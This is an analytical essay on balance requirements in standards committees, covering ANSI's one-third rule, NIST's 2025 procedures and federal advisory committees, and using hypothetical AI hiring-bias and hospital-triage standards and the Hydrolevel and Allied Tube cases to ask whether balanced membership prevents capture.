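# Does balanced membership make AI standards committees work?

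## What a balanced committee is and how to tell whether it works

A technical standard sets out how to measure something, how well a product or service must perform, or how products from different makers must fit together. Most standards are written by committees of volunteers, many of whom represent an employer. The committees usually belong to private organisations called standards bodies. Many standards bodies follow a balance requirement, a rule that spreads a committee's membership or votes over different interests so that the companies that will have to meet a standard can't write it alone. Engineers have argued about such rules for more than a century. The argument now matters for artificial intelligence too, because lawmakers rely on standards for technical detail that their statutes leave out.

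Suppose a committee is writing a standard for testing whether hiring software is biased. The software reads job applications and ranks them, and the worry is that it ranks women or older people lower for no good reason. The committee has to decide which groups of applicants testers should compare, how many applications the test needs, and how large a gap between groups counts as a failure. Each choice disadvantages someone, because the software's vendors want a cheap test, the employers who buy it want a test that protects them when a rejected applicant sues, and the applicants want one that catches bias.

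### From first draft to law

In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, accredits more than 200 standards bodies and sets the minimum procedure they must follow. The current rules are the January 2025 edition of its *Essential Requirements* (ANSI, 2025). ANSI told accredited bodies to confirm by March 9, 2026 that they comply with that edition (ANSI, 2026).

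Under these rules, the hiring standard would start with a public notice of the project. Outsiders then have 30 days to object, for instance because another standard already covers the subject. A working group, typically a few people who know the subject, writes the draft, and the standards body puts it out for public comment. The standards body must try to resolve every objection and tell each objector in writing what it did and why. Unresolved objections go to the consensus body, the group that votes on whether to approve the standard, and its members may change their votes in response.

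Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, so it does not require unanimity. ANSI's example of a workable threshold requires a majority of the consensus body to return a ballot, abstentions included, and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no to approve. Anyone harmed by a procedural failure can appeal, first to the standards body and then to ANSI. For example, a group representing job applicants could appeal because the committee ignored its comment on sample size, but the standards body need not hear an appeal based only on the claim that the sample size is wrong.

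A standard is voluntary at first, but it can gain legal effect when a public authority adopts it. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, writes the National Electrical Code, and Contreras (2019), in *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, notes that local governments copy much of it into their building rules. A federal statute signed in 1996 directs American agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies. In the European Union, a standards body writes a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request to support a law. Once the Commission officially cites the standard, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

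Agencies don't always review private standards closely before adopting them. When the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration needed workplace rules in the early 1970s, it uncritically adopted many private standards, some of them fifty years old, according to the legal scholar Robert Hamilton, cited in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021). If a city required every employer to use only hiring software that passes the committee's test, applicants would be subject to a rule that a private committee wrote, quite possibly without their participation.

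### Balance, openness, dominance and expertise

The oldest balance rule that Baron and colleagues describe dates from 1898, when the International Association for Testing Materials wanted its committees split almost equally between producers and consumers. "Consumers" meant railway companies buying steel, not members of the public. The association wanted this balance because it could not force anyone to use its standards, and a standard that suited only the steelmakers would have gone unused.

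A different idea of balance emerged in the 1960s and 1970s, when critics such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader charged that large corporations were writing standards for their own benefit and wanted consumers, workers and small firms on the committees. Baron and colleagues call this societal balance. For the hiring standard, vendors are producers and employers are users, so a committee split evenly between them would satisfy the 1898 idea of balance without including any job applicants.

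People often confuse balance with openness, which means only that anyone with an interest may join. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's protocols, has no balance rule and charges no membership fee. It told the federal government in 2012 that a balance requirement largely duplicates openness and due process, and Contreras, who has served as its lawyer, regards the results as effective and widely admired. But open membership also allows one side to recruit enough people to swing a vote. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was to vote on whether the electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. The decision required a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting. Steel conduit makers and their allies recruited 230 people to join and vote no, and spent over $100,000 on their fees and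 attendance. Group leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court let stand an antitrust verdict against Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit maker.

Lack of dominance is different from balance. ANSI defines dominance as authority or influence, through superior leverage, strength or representation, that prevents fair consideration of other views. A vendor whose engineers wrote the only workable test software could dominate the hiring committee with only one seat. In guidance quoted by Baron and colleagues, ANSI accepts that dominance can occur on a balanced committee and need not occur on an unbalanced one. ANSI requires no test for dominance unless an interested party alleges it in writing.

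Finally, the need for expertise can conflict with balance, because the people who know how ranking software behaves mostly work for the firms that build it. Baron and colleagues find that few qualified experts volunteer to speak for consumers, workers or the environment, and that the substitutes can be unlikely ones, such as the retailer Sears Roebuck, which once sat on ANSI's Consumer Council. The *Essential Requirements* ask for users with technical knowledge "whenever possible" and forbid unreasonable technical hurdles to voting membership. A layperson can therefore hold the applicants' seat, but may be unable to follow the argument about sample sizes.

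### Seats, votes and who turns up

The hiring committee could have 12 seats, divided equally among vendors, employers and applicants. Each of these is an interest category, the group under which a standards body counts a member for balance. If vendors attend 90% of the time, employers 60% and the applicants' representatives 30%, the average meeting has 3.6 vendors, 2.4 employers and 1.2 people speaking for applicants. That is 50%, 33% and 17% of the average attendance of 7.2.

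ANSI requires that absent members get a chance to vote, so votes can stay balanced even when attendance doesn't. Some bodies go further and count votes by category. At the Digital Video Broadcasting project, a European industry consortium, no decision passes without a majority of each constituency's representatives. Under an ordinary two-thirds rule, one category can approve a standard alone. Suppose all four vendors on a 12-member committee vote yes, two other members vote no, one abstains and five never return the ballot. Seven of the 12 have cast ballots, which is a majority, and four of the six who voted yes or no approve, which is two-thirds. The standard meets ANSI's example threshold with only vendors in favour, though the two objectors would still be entitled to written answers and could still appeal.

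Committee members vote yes or no on text that somebody else wrote. Hamilton observed the American standards body ASTM, which enforces numerical balance on its voting committees, and found that smaller expert groups drawn largely from industry did much of the detailed drafting. Contreras concludes from this that quotas may not achieve their purpose at all. Effective participation, meaning attending, drafting, commenting and voting, can therefore be badly skewed even when a committee's seats and votes both look balanced.

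The label on a seat can also mislead. Committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new medicines include a patient representative and a consumer representative. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) checked 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took drug-company money that year. At 11%, the money came from the maker of the drug under review. They counted a group as unfunded when they could not identify its donors, so the true figures are probably higher. They did not examine whether the ties changed any votes.

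### The argument for balance

The case for balance is rarely written out, but it seems to be that interests bias members' judgement, that members with opposing biases check each other, and that a result that survives this checking is sounder and accepted by more people.

The best evidence that interests bias judgement comes from medicine. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (2019), reviewers with financial ties to industry were five times as likely as other reviewers to report no link between sugary drinks and weight gain. This is a correlation, and companies may hire people who already agree with them. Committees that write treatment guidelines are more like standards committees, but the evidence on them is much weaker. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (2023) cites a review that estimated favourable recommendations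 were 26% more likely where conflicts of interest existed (relative risk 1.26, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69), a result compatible with no effect. Balance rules also depend on a member's category predicting the direction of the bias, and the drug-committee figures give some reason to doubt that it does.

Baron and colleagues describe how opposed biases could check each other. On a mixed committee, any group with a stake must persuade many people who don't share it, so it has to argue on technical merit. This works only if the interests are opposed on the point at issue, and if the opponents are present, can spot a slanted proposal, and have the power to stop it. Vendors and employers, for example, sit in different categories, but both may prefer a lenient bias test. The committee of 12 would then split eight to four on that question.

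I think most engineers would agree that the weakest step is concluding that a checked result is sound, because committees can bargain as well as reason.

A compromise on the number of applications in the bias test can be fair to both parties and still leave the test unreliable. Suppose software shortlists 50% of men and 45% of women with equal qualifications. With 200 applications from each group, a conventional significance test (at the 5% level) detects that gap only about 17% of the time. With 1,800 from each, it does so about 85% of the time. If vendors ask for 200, applicants ask for 1,800 and they agree on 1,000, the test detects the gap about 61% of the time and misses it in nearly two cases out of five. Baron and colleagues make the same point about conduit, arguing that nobody would trust a standard that called for one coat of plastic and one coat of steel to keep both industries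 happy.

The claim that balance makes people more likely to accept a standard needs separate evidence. In a 2019 survey that Baron and colleagues cite, 89% of stakeholders agreed that standards bodies should ensure balance when they consider a significant new policy. This shows support for the principle, but it doesn't show whether people accept a particular standard because a balanced committee wrote it. A job applicant who has never heard of the committee can hardly be reassured by its membership.

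Not all officials have favoured balance either. In 1978, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer protection agency, declined to propose a balance requirement because they thought it costly and impractical, and doubted that balanced voting would prevent harmful results. Contreras adds that giving a very small group and a very large one equal votes can itself skew a decision.

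### Why the applicants' seats stay empty

The 30% attendance in the example was invented, but economic theory gives a good reason to expect something like it. The economist Mancur Olson set out the reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) and summarised it in a dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008). When a group shares an interest, whatever advances that interest benefits every member, including those who did nothing, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. A member who acts gets only a share of the benefit, and that share shrinks as the group grows, from a tenth in a group of ten identical members to a millionth in a group of a million.

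In a hypothetical example, a lenient bias test would save five vendors $2 million each, or $10 million in total. Sending an engineer to the committee for two years costs $400,000, so any one vendor would gain even if it paid the full amount. The same test would cost a million applicants $50 million in total, five times what the vendors save, but each applicant would lose only $50 and so would not spend $400,000 to prevent it.

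Large groups can overcome this with what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward members who contribute or penalize those who don't. The standard example is a trade union that makes membership a condition of employment. Rejected job applicants have no such incentives. Olson observed that no major country has most of its consumers in an organization that works mainly for consumers.

A balance requirement can reserve a seat for a group like this, but it doesn't provide a representative or pay their salary. The European Commission funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests, and ASTM has funded consumer representatives. Baron and colleagues judge that such efforts have not produced significant participation in most standards work.

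### What would count as capture

An industry that turns up in force and gets a standard it likes has not necessarily captured anything. Capture is the steering of a rule away from its public purpose towards the interest of those it governs. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers diagnose it far too readily, and they set a high bar. The steering has to be consistent or repeated, and it has to come about through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture should therefore:

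- offer an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest;
- show that the special interest meant to cause the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

To show that vendors captured the hiring standard, a critic might first argue that the public interest requires a test that catches a five-point gap at least four times in five, which takes roughly 1,560 applications per group. An early draft that asked for 1,600 and a final text that asks for 200 would be evidence of a shift away from that interest. The remaining evidence would be ballot comments or emails in which vendors pressed for the cut, and a record of the committee giving way. The final text and satisfied vendors would not be enough to show capture, because the vendors might have had a good technical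 argument, or industry and the public might have wanted the same thing. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, fault generations of research for going no further than this sort of match between decisions and industry wishes.

They also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule, or with a completely new one. Under weak capture, special interests have reduced the rule's benefit, but it is still better than no rule. A bias test that catches the gap 61% of the time could be weakly captured and well worth keeping.

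### Four tests and a problem of comparison

Besides capture, a committee can be tested for deadlock, soundness and legitimacy. Deadlock means failing to decide, or deciding too late for the standard to serve its purpose. It can mostly be judged from dates. If employers must comply with a hiring law in January and the bias test appears two years later, the committee has failed them even if the test is good. A sound standard is technically correct, testable and sufficient for its stated purpose. Two competent laboratories that apply the bias test to the same software should reach the same verdict, and the test should measure bias. A standard is legitimate if both the participants and affected people outside the committee accept that it was rightly made. Withdrawals, appeals and public protests are evidence against legitimacy, but a lack of protest may only mean that people outside didn't know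 about the standard.

A committee can meet one criterion at the expense of another. Giving every membership category a veto makes it hard for any one of them to capture the committee, but it also makes deadlock more likely. A small group of vendors' engineers might produce a sound test in six months, but applicants would have no reason to trust it.

Comparing balanced committees with unbalanced ones can give a misleading picture of whether balance helps, because balance rules aren't assigned at random. In 1974 ANSI set stricter balance limits for committees on safety standards than for those on ordinary product standards. Disputes over safety are likely to be bitter, which could make balance look less effective than it is. Selection could also make balance look more effective than it is. Baron and colleagues point out that standards bodies choose the most exacting balance rules, numerical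 quotas, for themselves, and organisations whose members already get along may find it easiest to agree on them.

Comparing overall failure rates can mislead if balanced and unbalanced committees face different kinds of disputes. In an invented example, hard disputes end in failure 60% of the time without balance and 40% with it, while easy disputes fail 10% of the time without balance and 5% with it. Balance helps in both cases. But if 80% of balanced committees face hard disputes, compared with 20% of unbalanced ones, then balanced committees fail 33% of the time overall and unbalanced ones only 20%. A researcher who looked only at the totals would conclude that balance does harm. If balanced committees mostly faced easy disputes instead, balance would appear to help even if it had no effect.

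Better evidence comes from a committee that changed its rules while working on much the same subject, or from a drafting record detailed enough to show who proposed a change, who objected, and whether the objection affected the text.

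## The one-third rule in American standards committees

Under ANSI (2025), no interest category should hold more than one-third of the seats on a consensus body for a safety-related standard, or a majority of the seats for any other standard. ANSI calls these limits the "historical" criteria for balance. It doesn't order a committee that exceeds them to stop work, but the standards body must reach out to the missing groups unless ANSI has approved a different formula for it.

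A standards body only has to try to recruit a balanced committee. ANSI's 2016 guidance, which Baron and colleagues quote, suggests webinars, social media posts, direct mail and phone calls, with a reminder to document the calls. A body that did all of this would apparently meet the requirement even if it recruited nobody.

ANSI requires a test for dominance only after a written complaint, so whether a committee is tested depends largely on outsiders. They can ask for the list of members, with their affiliations and interest categories, but only if they know the committee exists.

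### What the limits do to a vote

Suppose a committee of 15 is writing a standard for testing AI systems that help hospitals decide which patients to treat first. Five members work for companies that develop these systems, and five work for hospitals that deploy them. The other five, mostly academics and consultants, count as general interest. The standard concerns safety and each category has exactly one-third of the seats, so the committee is balanced.

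The one-third limit prevents any single category from blocking a standard under ANSI's example voting threshold, which requires approval from at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no. If all 15 members vote and the five developers oppose a strict test, the other ten can still pass it, because ten is exactly two-thirds of 15. The looser limit for other standards only bars a category from holding a majority, so developers could hold seven seats. If all seven voted no, the test would get only eight votes, or 53%, and fail.

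This holds only if everybody votes. If one hospital representative forgets to return the ballot, the proposal gets nine votes out of 14, or 64%, under the strict test, and the five developers block it.

### Who counts as a developer

Now suppose developers pay three of the five general-interest members to take part. Developers then have 8 of the 15 votes on their side, which breaks both limits. If the other seven members did not vote, those eight could approve a weak test.

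ANSI classifies committee members by the interest they represent. Members, including consultants, typically go into the category of their employer or of the sponsor they represent. The general-interest category is only for people whose interests no other category covers. ANSI requires disclosure of any funding a member receives from the standards body or anyone else, so that the standards body can decide whether the money changes the member's category.

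In the example, the three paid members would count as developers. The committee would then have eight developers, five hospital representatives and two general-interest members, and the standards body would have to look for more people outside the developers' category. One recruit would end the developers' majority, but bringing their share back to one-third would take nine, for a committee of 24, unless some developers gave up their seats.

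This works when a company pays for the committee work itself and somebody reports the payment, but it works much less well with indirect money. ANSI defines a sponsor as an organisation that provides funds specifically to support a person's participation in the committee. If a developer gives a professor's laboratory $2 million for research and the university pays for the professor's travel to meetings, the developer is not a sponsor under that definition. The broader rule on funding might cover the grant, but ANSI doesn't specify how much money, or what kind, should move a member to another category. When a member sits as an individual, outsiders are entitled to the person's name, sponsors and interest category, so they might never learn about the grant.

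Members who represent an organisation raise a similar problem. Outsiders can find out which organisation a member represents, but ANSI gives them no right to know who funds it. A patient group that depends on donations from developers could sit in the general-interest category, much like the funded patient representatives whom Kanter and Mankowitz found on drug committees. A member may also own shares in a developer, or hope to work for one, without having received any funding.

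Stricter classification might also remove many of the people who understand the systems from the general-interest category, if any grant from a developer made an academic count as a developer. Some organisations also belong in two categories, such as a hospital chain that builds its own software. In a 1983 report summarised by Baron and colleagues, Federal Trade Commission staff found that standards bodies often classified people imperfectly.

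### Where the rule came from

American engineers had practical reasons for balancing committees before they had legal ones. Early on, railway companies were strong in the civil engineers' society, steelmakers dominated the mining engineers' society, and each society wrote its own standards for railway track. In 1920 ANSI's forerunner required its committees to balance "producers, consumers, and general interests". ANSI still asks standards bodies to consider at least those three categories, though it now calls the consumer category "user".

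ANSI adopted the one-third and majority limits in 1974. At first, a board had to approve a committee's list of members in advance, and one of its criteria was whether the voting members were balanced. Bills introduced in Congress in 1975 and 1977 would have gone further by having the Federal Trade Commission write balance rules for standards bodies generally, but they never got past committee. In 1983, before there was a duty of outreach, ANSI gave up the advance check, relabelled the limits as historical and began testing for dominance only when someone complained.

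The 1983 change might have made a good natural experiment, since many of the same standards bodies worked under both versions of the rule. But Baron and colleagues trace how the rules changed without examining whether the standards got better or worse.

They suggest that ANSI may have relaxed its rules because of competition. In the 1980s many computer firms left the established standards bodies for consortia, smaller groups of companies that wanted similar things and could agree faster. A contest over how to connect computers gives some support to the idea that broad inclusion slows work down. Many governments backed OSI, a set of network standards that an international committee developed by open consensus, but conflicts between computer makers and telephone operators undermined it. The engineers who designed the internet's protocols were a more uniform group, and their protocols won. Those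 engineers were also well funded and insulated from commercial pressure, so the mix of members can't be the whole explanation.

#### Procurement and trade

The federal government uses private standards in buying and regulating, so it has had to decide which standards bodies to trust. Its policy is Circular A-119, a memorandum from the White House budget office. The 1980 version required standards bodies in which federal staff took part to invite a broad range of interests, including consumers, small businesses and labour. Under the Reagan administration, the budget office deleted this requirement in 1982 as "inappropriate, burdensome and costly". It restored balance in 1998 as part of the definition of a voluntary consensus standards body, but didn't explain the term until 2016, when it defined balance as meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties, with no single interest dominating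 the decisions. None of these versions set a quota or applied the separate statutory duty of fair balance that binds federal advisory committees.

Governments worry that other countries will use standards to keep out imports, so in 1994 the World Trade Organization adopted a code of good practice for writing them. The code does not require balance, and a decision that supplemented it in 2000 calls only for standards bodies to seek input from a wide range of interests. A 1994 guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart called for balanced representation of producers, buyers and consumers. In 2019, however, ISO told its national members that "Quotas shall not be used" because technical sectors differ too much. ANSI is the American member of ISO, so its one-third limit fits poorly with that advice.

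#### Antitrust

Antitrust law matters to standards bodies because their committees bring competitors together to decide which products meet a standard. In 1962 the Justice Department obtained indictments against Johns-Manville, a maker of asbestos-cement pipe, on charges that it got two standards bodies to adopt specifications that would shut out foreign pipe. The court cleared one of those bodies, ASTM, which enforces numerical balance, and the judge praised the balance of interests on its committees. If the charges were right, though, Johns-Manville had used a balanced standards body against its competitors.

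The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies a legal incentive to balance interests. A qualifying body that loses an antitrust case doesn't have to pay triple damages, and courts must weigh the benefits of its conduct against the harm to competition instead of condemning the conduct outright. To qualify, a body must have procedures that include a balance of interests. The act doesn't define the phrase, but its preamble describes balancing interests so that no single group dominates.

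In 2018 NSS Labs, a company that tested security software, sued Symantec, other software vendors and a testing association to which they belonged, alleging that they had agreed to boycott testers who didn't follow the association's standard. The Justice Department argued in 2019 that the court couldn't assume the act protected the association, because whether the association had a balance of interests was a question of fact. The same year, the department objected to how mobile phone operators had written a standard through their trade association. It had "significant concerns" that the operators had stacked the procedures in their favour and that the standard helped them keep phones locked to their networks.

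### How much standards bodies differ

With many sources and few definitions, standards bodies have adopted very different rules. The table shows how five of these rules, as Baron and colleagues describe them, apply to a 15-member committee with seven developers, five deployers and three general-interest members.

| Standards body | Rule on membership | Are seven developers allowed? |
|---|---|---|
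| ANSI, safety standards | No category above one-third | No, and outreach must follow |
| ANSI, other standards | No category with a majority | Yes |
| ASTM | Producers may not outnumber all other voting members combined | Yes, by one seat |
| DIN (Germany) | Interests in reasonable proportion to each other, with no quotas | A matter of judgement |
| Internet Engineering Task Force | No balance rule | Yes |

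ASTM is the strictest about timing, because its committees must achieve balance before they vote on a standard. If two more developers joined, making nine against eight, the ballot would have to wait until another user or general-interest member joined too. The Internet Engineering Task Force does have one numerical rule, for the committee that nominates its leaders. It picks ten volunteers at random, and if more than two have the same affiliation, it replaces the extras. Other organisations count votes by group. For electric grid standards, for example, each industry segment has its own share of the vote.

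### Hydrolevel and the letter nobody voted on

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted by the early 1980s. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler's water falls too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a newcomer, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won an important customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

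John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), James and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, to plan a response. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller vice president sent it. ASME's staff routinely forwarded such letters to the subcommittee's chairman, so Hardin answered the letter he had helped draft.

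ASME's procedures let a chairman reply without consulting the subcommittee if the reply was "unofficial", and Hardin did so. An ASME employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery in April 1971. The letter said that a time delay would leave no positive assurance that the water would stay above the danger point. This was bad engineering, because a device mounted high enough on the boiler can delay the cutoff briefly and still stop the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

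Hydrolevel found out months later and complained. In May 1972 the subcommittee voted to confirm part of the letter. James, by then its chairman, reported the vote to the main committee. In June the main committee wrote to Hydrolevel that it "confirmed the intent" of the original letter, but that the code was not meant to prohibit time delays. It added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold, for salvage value, everything it owned except its lawsuit. ASME investigated in 1974 and concluded that its officials had all acted properly. James's part in drafting the letter became public only in March 1975, in testimony to the Senate.

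The manipulation happened after ASME had finished the standard, when somebody asked what it meant. A one-third limit on the subcommittee would not have changed the first letter, because the subcommittee never saw it. If Hardin had been obliged to circulate the draft, a boiler owner or a rival manufacturer on the subcommittee might well have spotted the mistake. The later votes are only weak evidence of this. The main committee did correct the most damaging point, but the subcommittee backed the letter, and apparently nobody on either committee knew what James had done.

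A rule about officers would have addressed the problem more directly. Baron and colleagues note that DIN wants a committee's chair and vice-chair to represent different interests. ASME could also have barred Hardin from answering a letter he had helped to draft. Sending every question to a full committee would have been harder, since ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, according to the dissenting justices.

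The Court held ASME liable for what its officers had done in its name, even if they had acted only to help their employers. It reasoned that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuses, and that excusing it for abuses it hadn't approved would encourage it to ignore them. The case provides direct evidence of intent, which is rare in questions of capture. But it is a single episode, and Carpenter and Moss require steering that is consistent or repeated.

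### Allied Tube and the vote after the panel had finished

Before the famous vote in the dispute over plastic conduit at the National Fire Protection Association, a specialist panel with members from a wide range of groups considered the proposal. In their *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission list manufacturers, the electrical workers' union, contractors, utilities, builders, hospitals and testing laboratories among those serving on such panels. The panel rejected plastic conduit at first, then approved it in December 1979.

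The proposal then went to the annual meeting in May 1980, where it lost by 394 votes to 390. Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote, and the steel interests packed the meeting with 230 recruits. Allied Tube alone brought in 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Few of the 230 had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke against the proposal.

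If all 230 recruits voted no, about 70% of the other voters favoured plastic (390 to 164). The steel companies needed 226 extra votes to force a tie, which was enough to defeat the proposal, so they had four more than necessary. Each recruit cost them more than $430.

The steel companies' recruits would not have exceeded the one-third limit at that meeting. The 230 recruits were only 29% of the 784 people who voted, although steel interests who already belonged to the association could have pushed steel's share higher. A two-thirds threshold for approval would have made the plastic proposal easier to block. With 390 votes in favour, 196 against would have been enough, so the steel companies would have needed only 32 recruits.

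A balanced panel had approved the conduit, but it could not stop the steel companies because its decision was not final. The case is still a better argument for balance than it may seem, because a group with many interests reached a different result from a meeting open to anyone with the fee and a month's membership. But the panel had changed its own mind, which is a reason not to treat its final answer as obviously right.

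#### Was the steel companies' result wrong?

The code's public purpose is to prevent fires and deaths. At the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head* (1988), Allied's lawyer pointed out that the lower courts had found scientific evidence that the plastic was hazardous in a fire. The plastic's manufacturer appealed within the association and lost. It then asked for a temporary amendment, which the association also refused, partly because the directors still had doubts about safety. In 1984 the association allowed the conduit into the code, but only for buildings of up to three storeys.

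The jury found that the manufacturer had a full and effective appeal, and that the vote did not by itself settle whether the conduit would get into the code. But it also found that packing the meeting was a substantial factor in keeping the conduit out, subverted the association's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. The jury awarded $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled.

Justice Scalia asked the manufacturer's lawyer about steel companies that believed the plastic was dangerous and tried to persuade the other members. The lawyer had no objection to that, even if the companies acted together, but objected to replacing persuasion with hired votes. A justice also asked whether people would call the same tactic clever politics in Congress.

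In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Court's majority reasoned that partisanship is normal in politics, but that a private standard benefits competition only if safeguards keep members with an economic interest from biasing the process. Allied had followed the association's rules exactly, but the Court held that this did not by itself make the company's conduct valid. Two justices dissented.

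Good evidence shows that the steel companies meant to control the vote and succeeded. It is much less clear that they moved the code away from its public purpose, because the safety concern was real enough to shape the 1984 rule.

### AI standards under the rule

A standards body seeking ANSI's approval for an AI standard must follow the same balance rule as one writing a boiler standard. Two of its early decisions could matter more than the number of seats.

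The standards body first has to decide whether a standard is safety-related, and ANSI's balance criteria include no test for this. The hospital standard clearly qualifies. A bias test for hiring software is less clear, because biased software threatens people's livelihoods rather than their physical safety. If the standards body treats the bias test as an ordinary standard, vendors can hold seven of 15 seats instead of five, which is enough to block approval.

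A standards body has to choose the interest categories for its committees. ANSI suggests consumers, labour and the "directly affected public" as extra categories, but only requires standards bodies to consider producers, users and general interest. A committee that used just those three could put job applicants in the general-interest category with academics and auditors. It could then fill all the general-interest seats without including any applicants and still count as balanced.

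#### NIST's 2025 procedures

The Information Technology Laboratory of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has been accredited by ANSI since 1984. Its current rules, *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), took effect on July 1, 2025. They are written for biometrics, the recognition of people by fingerprints, faces and other traits. Much of today's biometric software is AI, although the procedures never use the term.

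NIST uses a canvass, which is a vote by correspondence. It lists organisations and individuals that the standard would affect, asks each one to join and agrees an interest category with it. Each then gets the complete draft and has 30 days to vote. No category may exceed 50% of the list, and if one does, NIST must make at least two separate attempts to recruit from the others. The procedures set no similar limit for the people who write the draft.

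Under NIST's rule, approval takes two-thirds of those voting and a majority of the whole list, leaving out abstentions and invalid ballots. The second condition prevents a result that ANSI's example threshold allows. In the 12-member committee described earlier, four vendors approved a standard alone because five other members never returned their ballots. With one abstention left out, NIST's rule would require six yes votes out of 11, so the vendors would fall two short.

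A no vote counts only if it comes with a written reason. The steel companies' recruits, who gave no reasons at the meeting, would have had to write something, though all 230 might have met the requirement by submitting the same sentence about fire. NIST also handles interpretations more openly than ASME did in 1971. It drafts them with outside experts, publishes the drafts and sends them to everyone on the canvass list for comment. Hardin could not have sent out his letter quietly under these rules. But the people on the list don't vote on interpretations, and NIST and the same experts decide what to do with the comments.

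Balance could also weaken because members who miss two ballots in a row lose their vote. If three of the five general-interest members on the hospital committee lost their votes this way, the five developers would hold 42% of the remaining 12. That share would be within NIST's limit and enough to block a standard even if all 12 members voted.

NIST has also split its old "user" category in two. Agencies that run biometric systems, such as police forces, are now "system owners", and those who use the systems in their work, such as crime laboratories, are "practitioners". Police forces could hold 45% of the votes and crime laboratories another 45% without either category exceeding the limit. ANSI forbids standards bodies from creating categories to avoid balance, though there is no sign that NIST intended this. The two groups do different jobs but may want similar things from a standard. People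 whose faces and fingerprints are in the databases have no category of their own.

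## Federal advisory committees and the duty of fair balance

ANSI's balance rule binds only the standards bodies that want its accreditation. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires balance on committees that advise the federal government. These committees mostly give advice instead of writing standards, but there are about a thousand of them and their membership lists are public, so they are a good place to study what happens when the law requires balance.

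Congress acted because advisory committees had multiplied and few people knew what they did. In 1970, a House committee estimated that more than 1,800 were advising the president and the agencies, with over 20,000 members and costs of about $75 million. Members of Congress complained of a "fifth branch" of government.

### What the Act covers

The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally applies to any group that the president or an agency sets up or controls to get advice, if at least one member comes from outside the federal government. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023, and statutes required 58% of them. The committees must announce their meetings, open them to the public and let people inspect their records. They can only advise, and a federal official makes the decision.

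A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. The Act doesn't define fair balance, and it sets no numerical limit like ANSI's one-third. Congress sometimes adds a more exact formula for a particular committee. Committees that advise on workplace safety must represent employers and workers equally, and five of the ten advisers on one Colorado conservation area must live in or near three named counties.

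When an agency creates a committee on its own initiative, it must file a plan showing that it will consider a cross-section of people who are affected, interested and qualified. When Congress or the president orders a committee, whoever drafts the order is supposed to provide for balance in the text.

Some influential people fall outside these rules. The Act doesn't cover a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee instead of to the agency, even if the subcommittee does most of the drafting. In 2005 a federal appeals court also held that a panel of officials advising the president doesn't come under the Act when outsiders join its meetings, as long as the outsiders have no vote or veto. Under that ruling, a lobbyist could attend every meeting and persuade every official without bringing the panel under the Act.

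### Representatives and independent experts

The head of the agency usually appoints the members, although some statutes give the choice to somebody else. The official who receives the advice therefore often decides who gives it.

Outside members generally serve either as representatives or as "special government employees". A representative speaks for an interest, such as an industry or a trade union. A special government employee serves as an individual expert and must give the government independent judgement. These experts are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law and must disclose their finances. They must also stay out of matters that affect their own money unless they qualify for an exemption or the agency grants a waiver. Representatives don't face the same restrictions because they aren't expected to be impartial.

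If an agency set up a committee on hiring software, a vendor's employee could serve as a representative and argue openly for a lenient bias test. But a professor who served as an expert and owned shares in the vendor might have to sell them or withdraw from the discussion.

An agency can balance representatives by counting how many speak for each interest. Balance is much harder to define among experts, who officially speak for no one. It could mean a mix of disciplines, methods or past conclusions. Even ten well-qualified experts with no financial conflicts could all agree with the agency that chose them.

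### Committees lean towards the president's party

The law professors Feinstein and Hemel (2020), in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, tested whether committees are balanced between left and right. They started with federal records of 334,248 people who served on 2,536 committees under four presidents, between fiscal years 1997 and 2017. They excluded panels that review grant applications, drew 2,500 people at random, and had research assistants match the names to a database of political donations.

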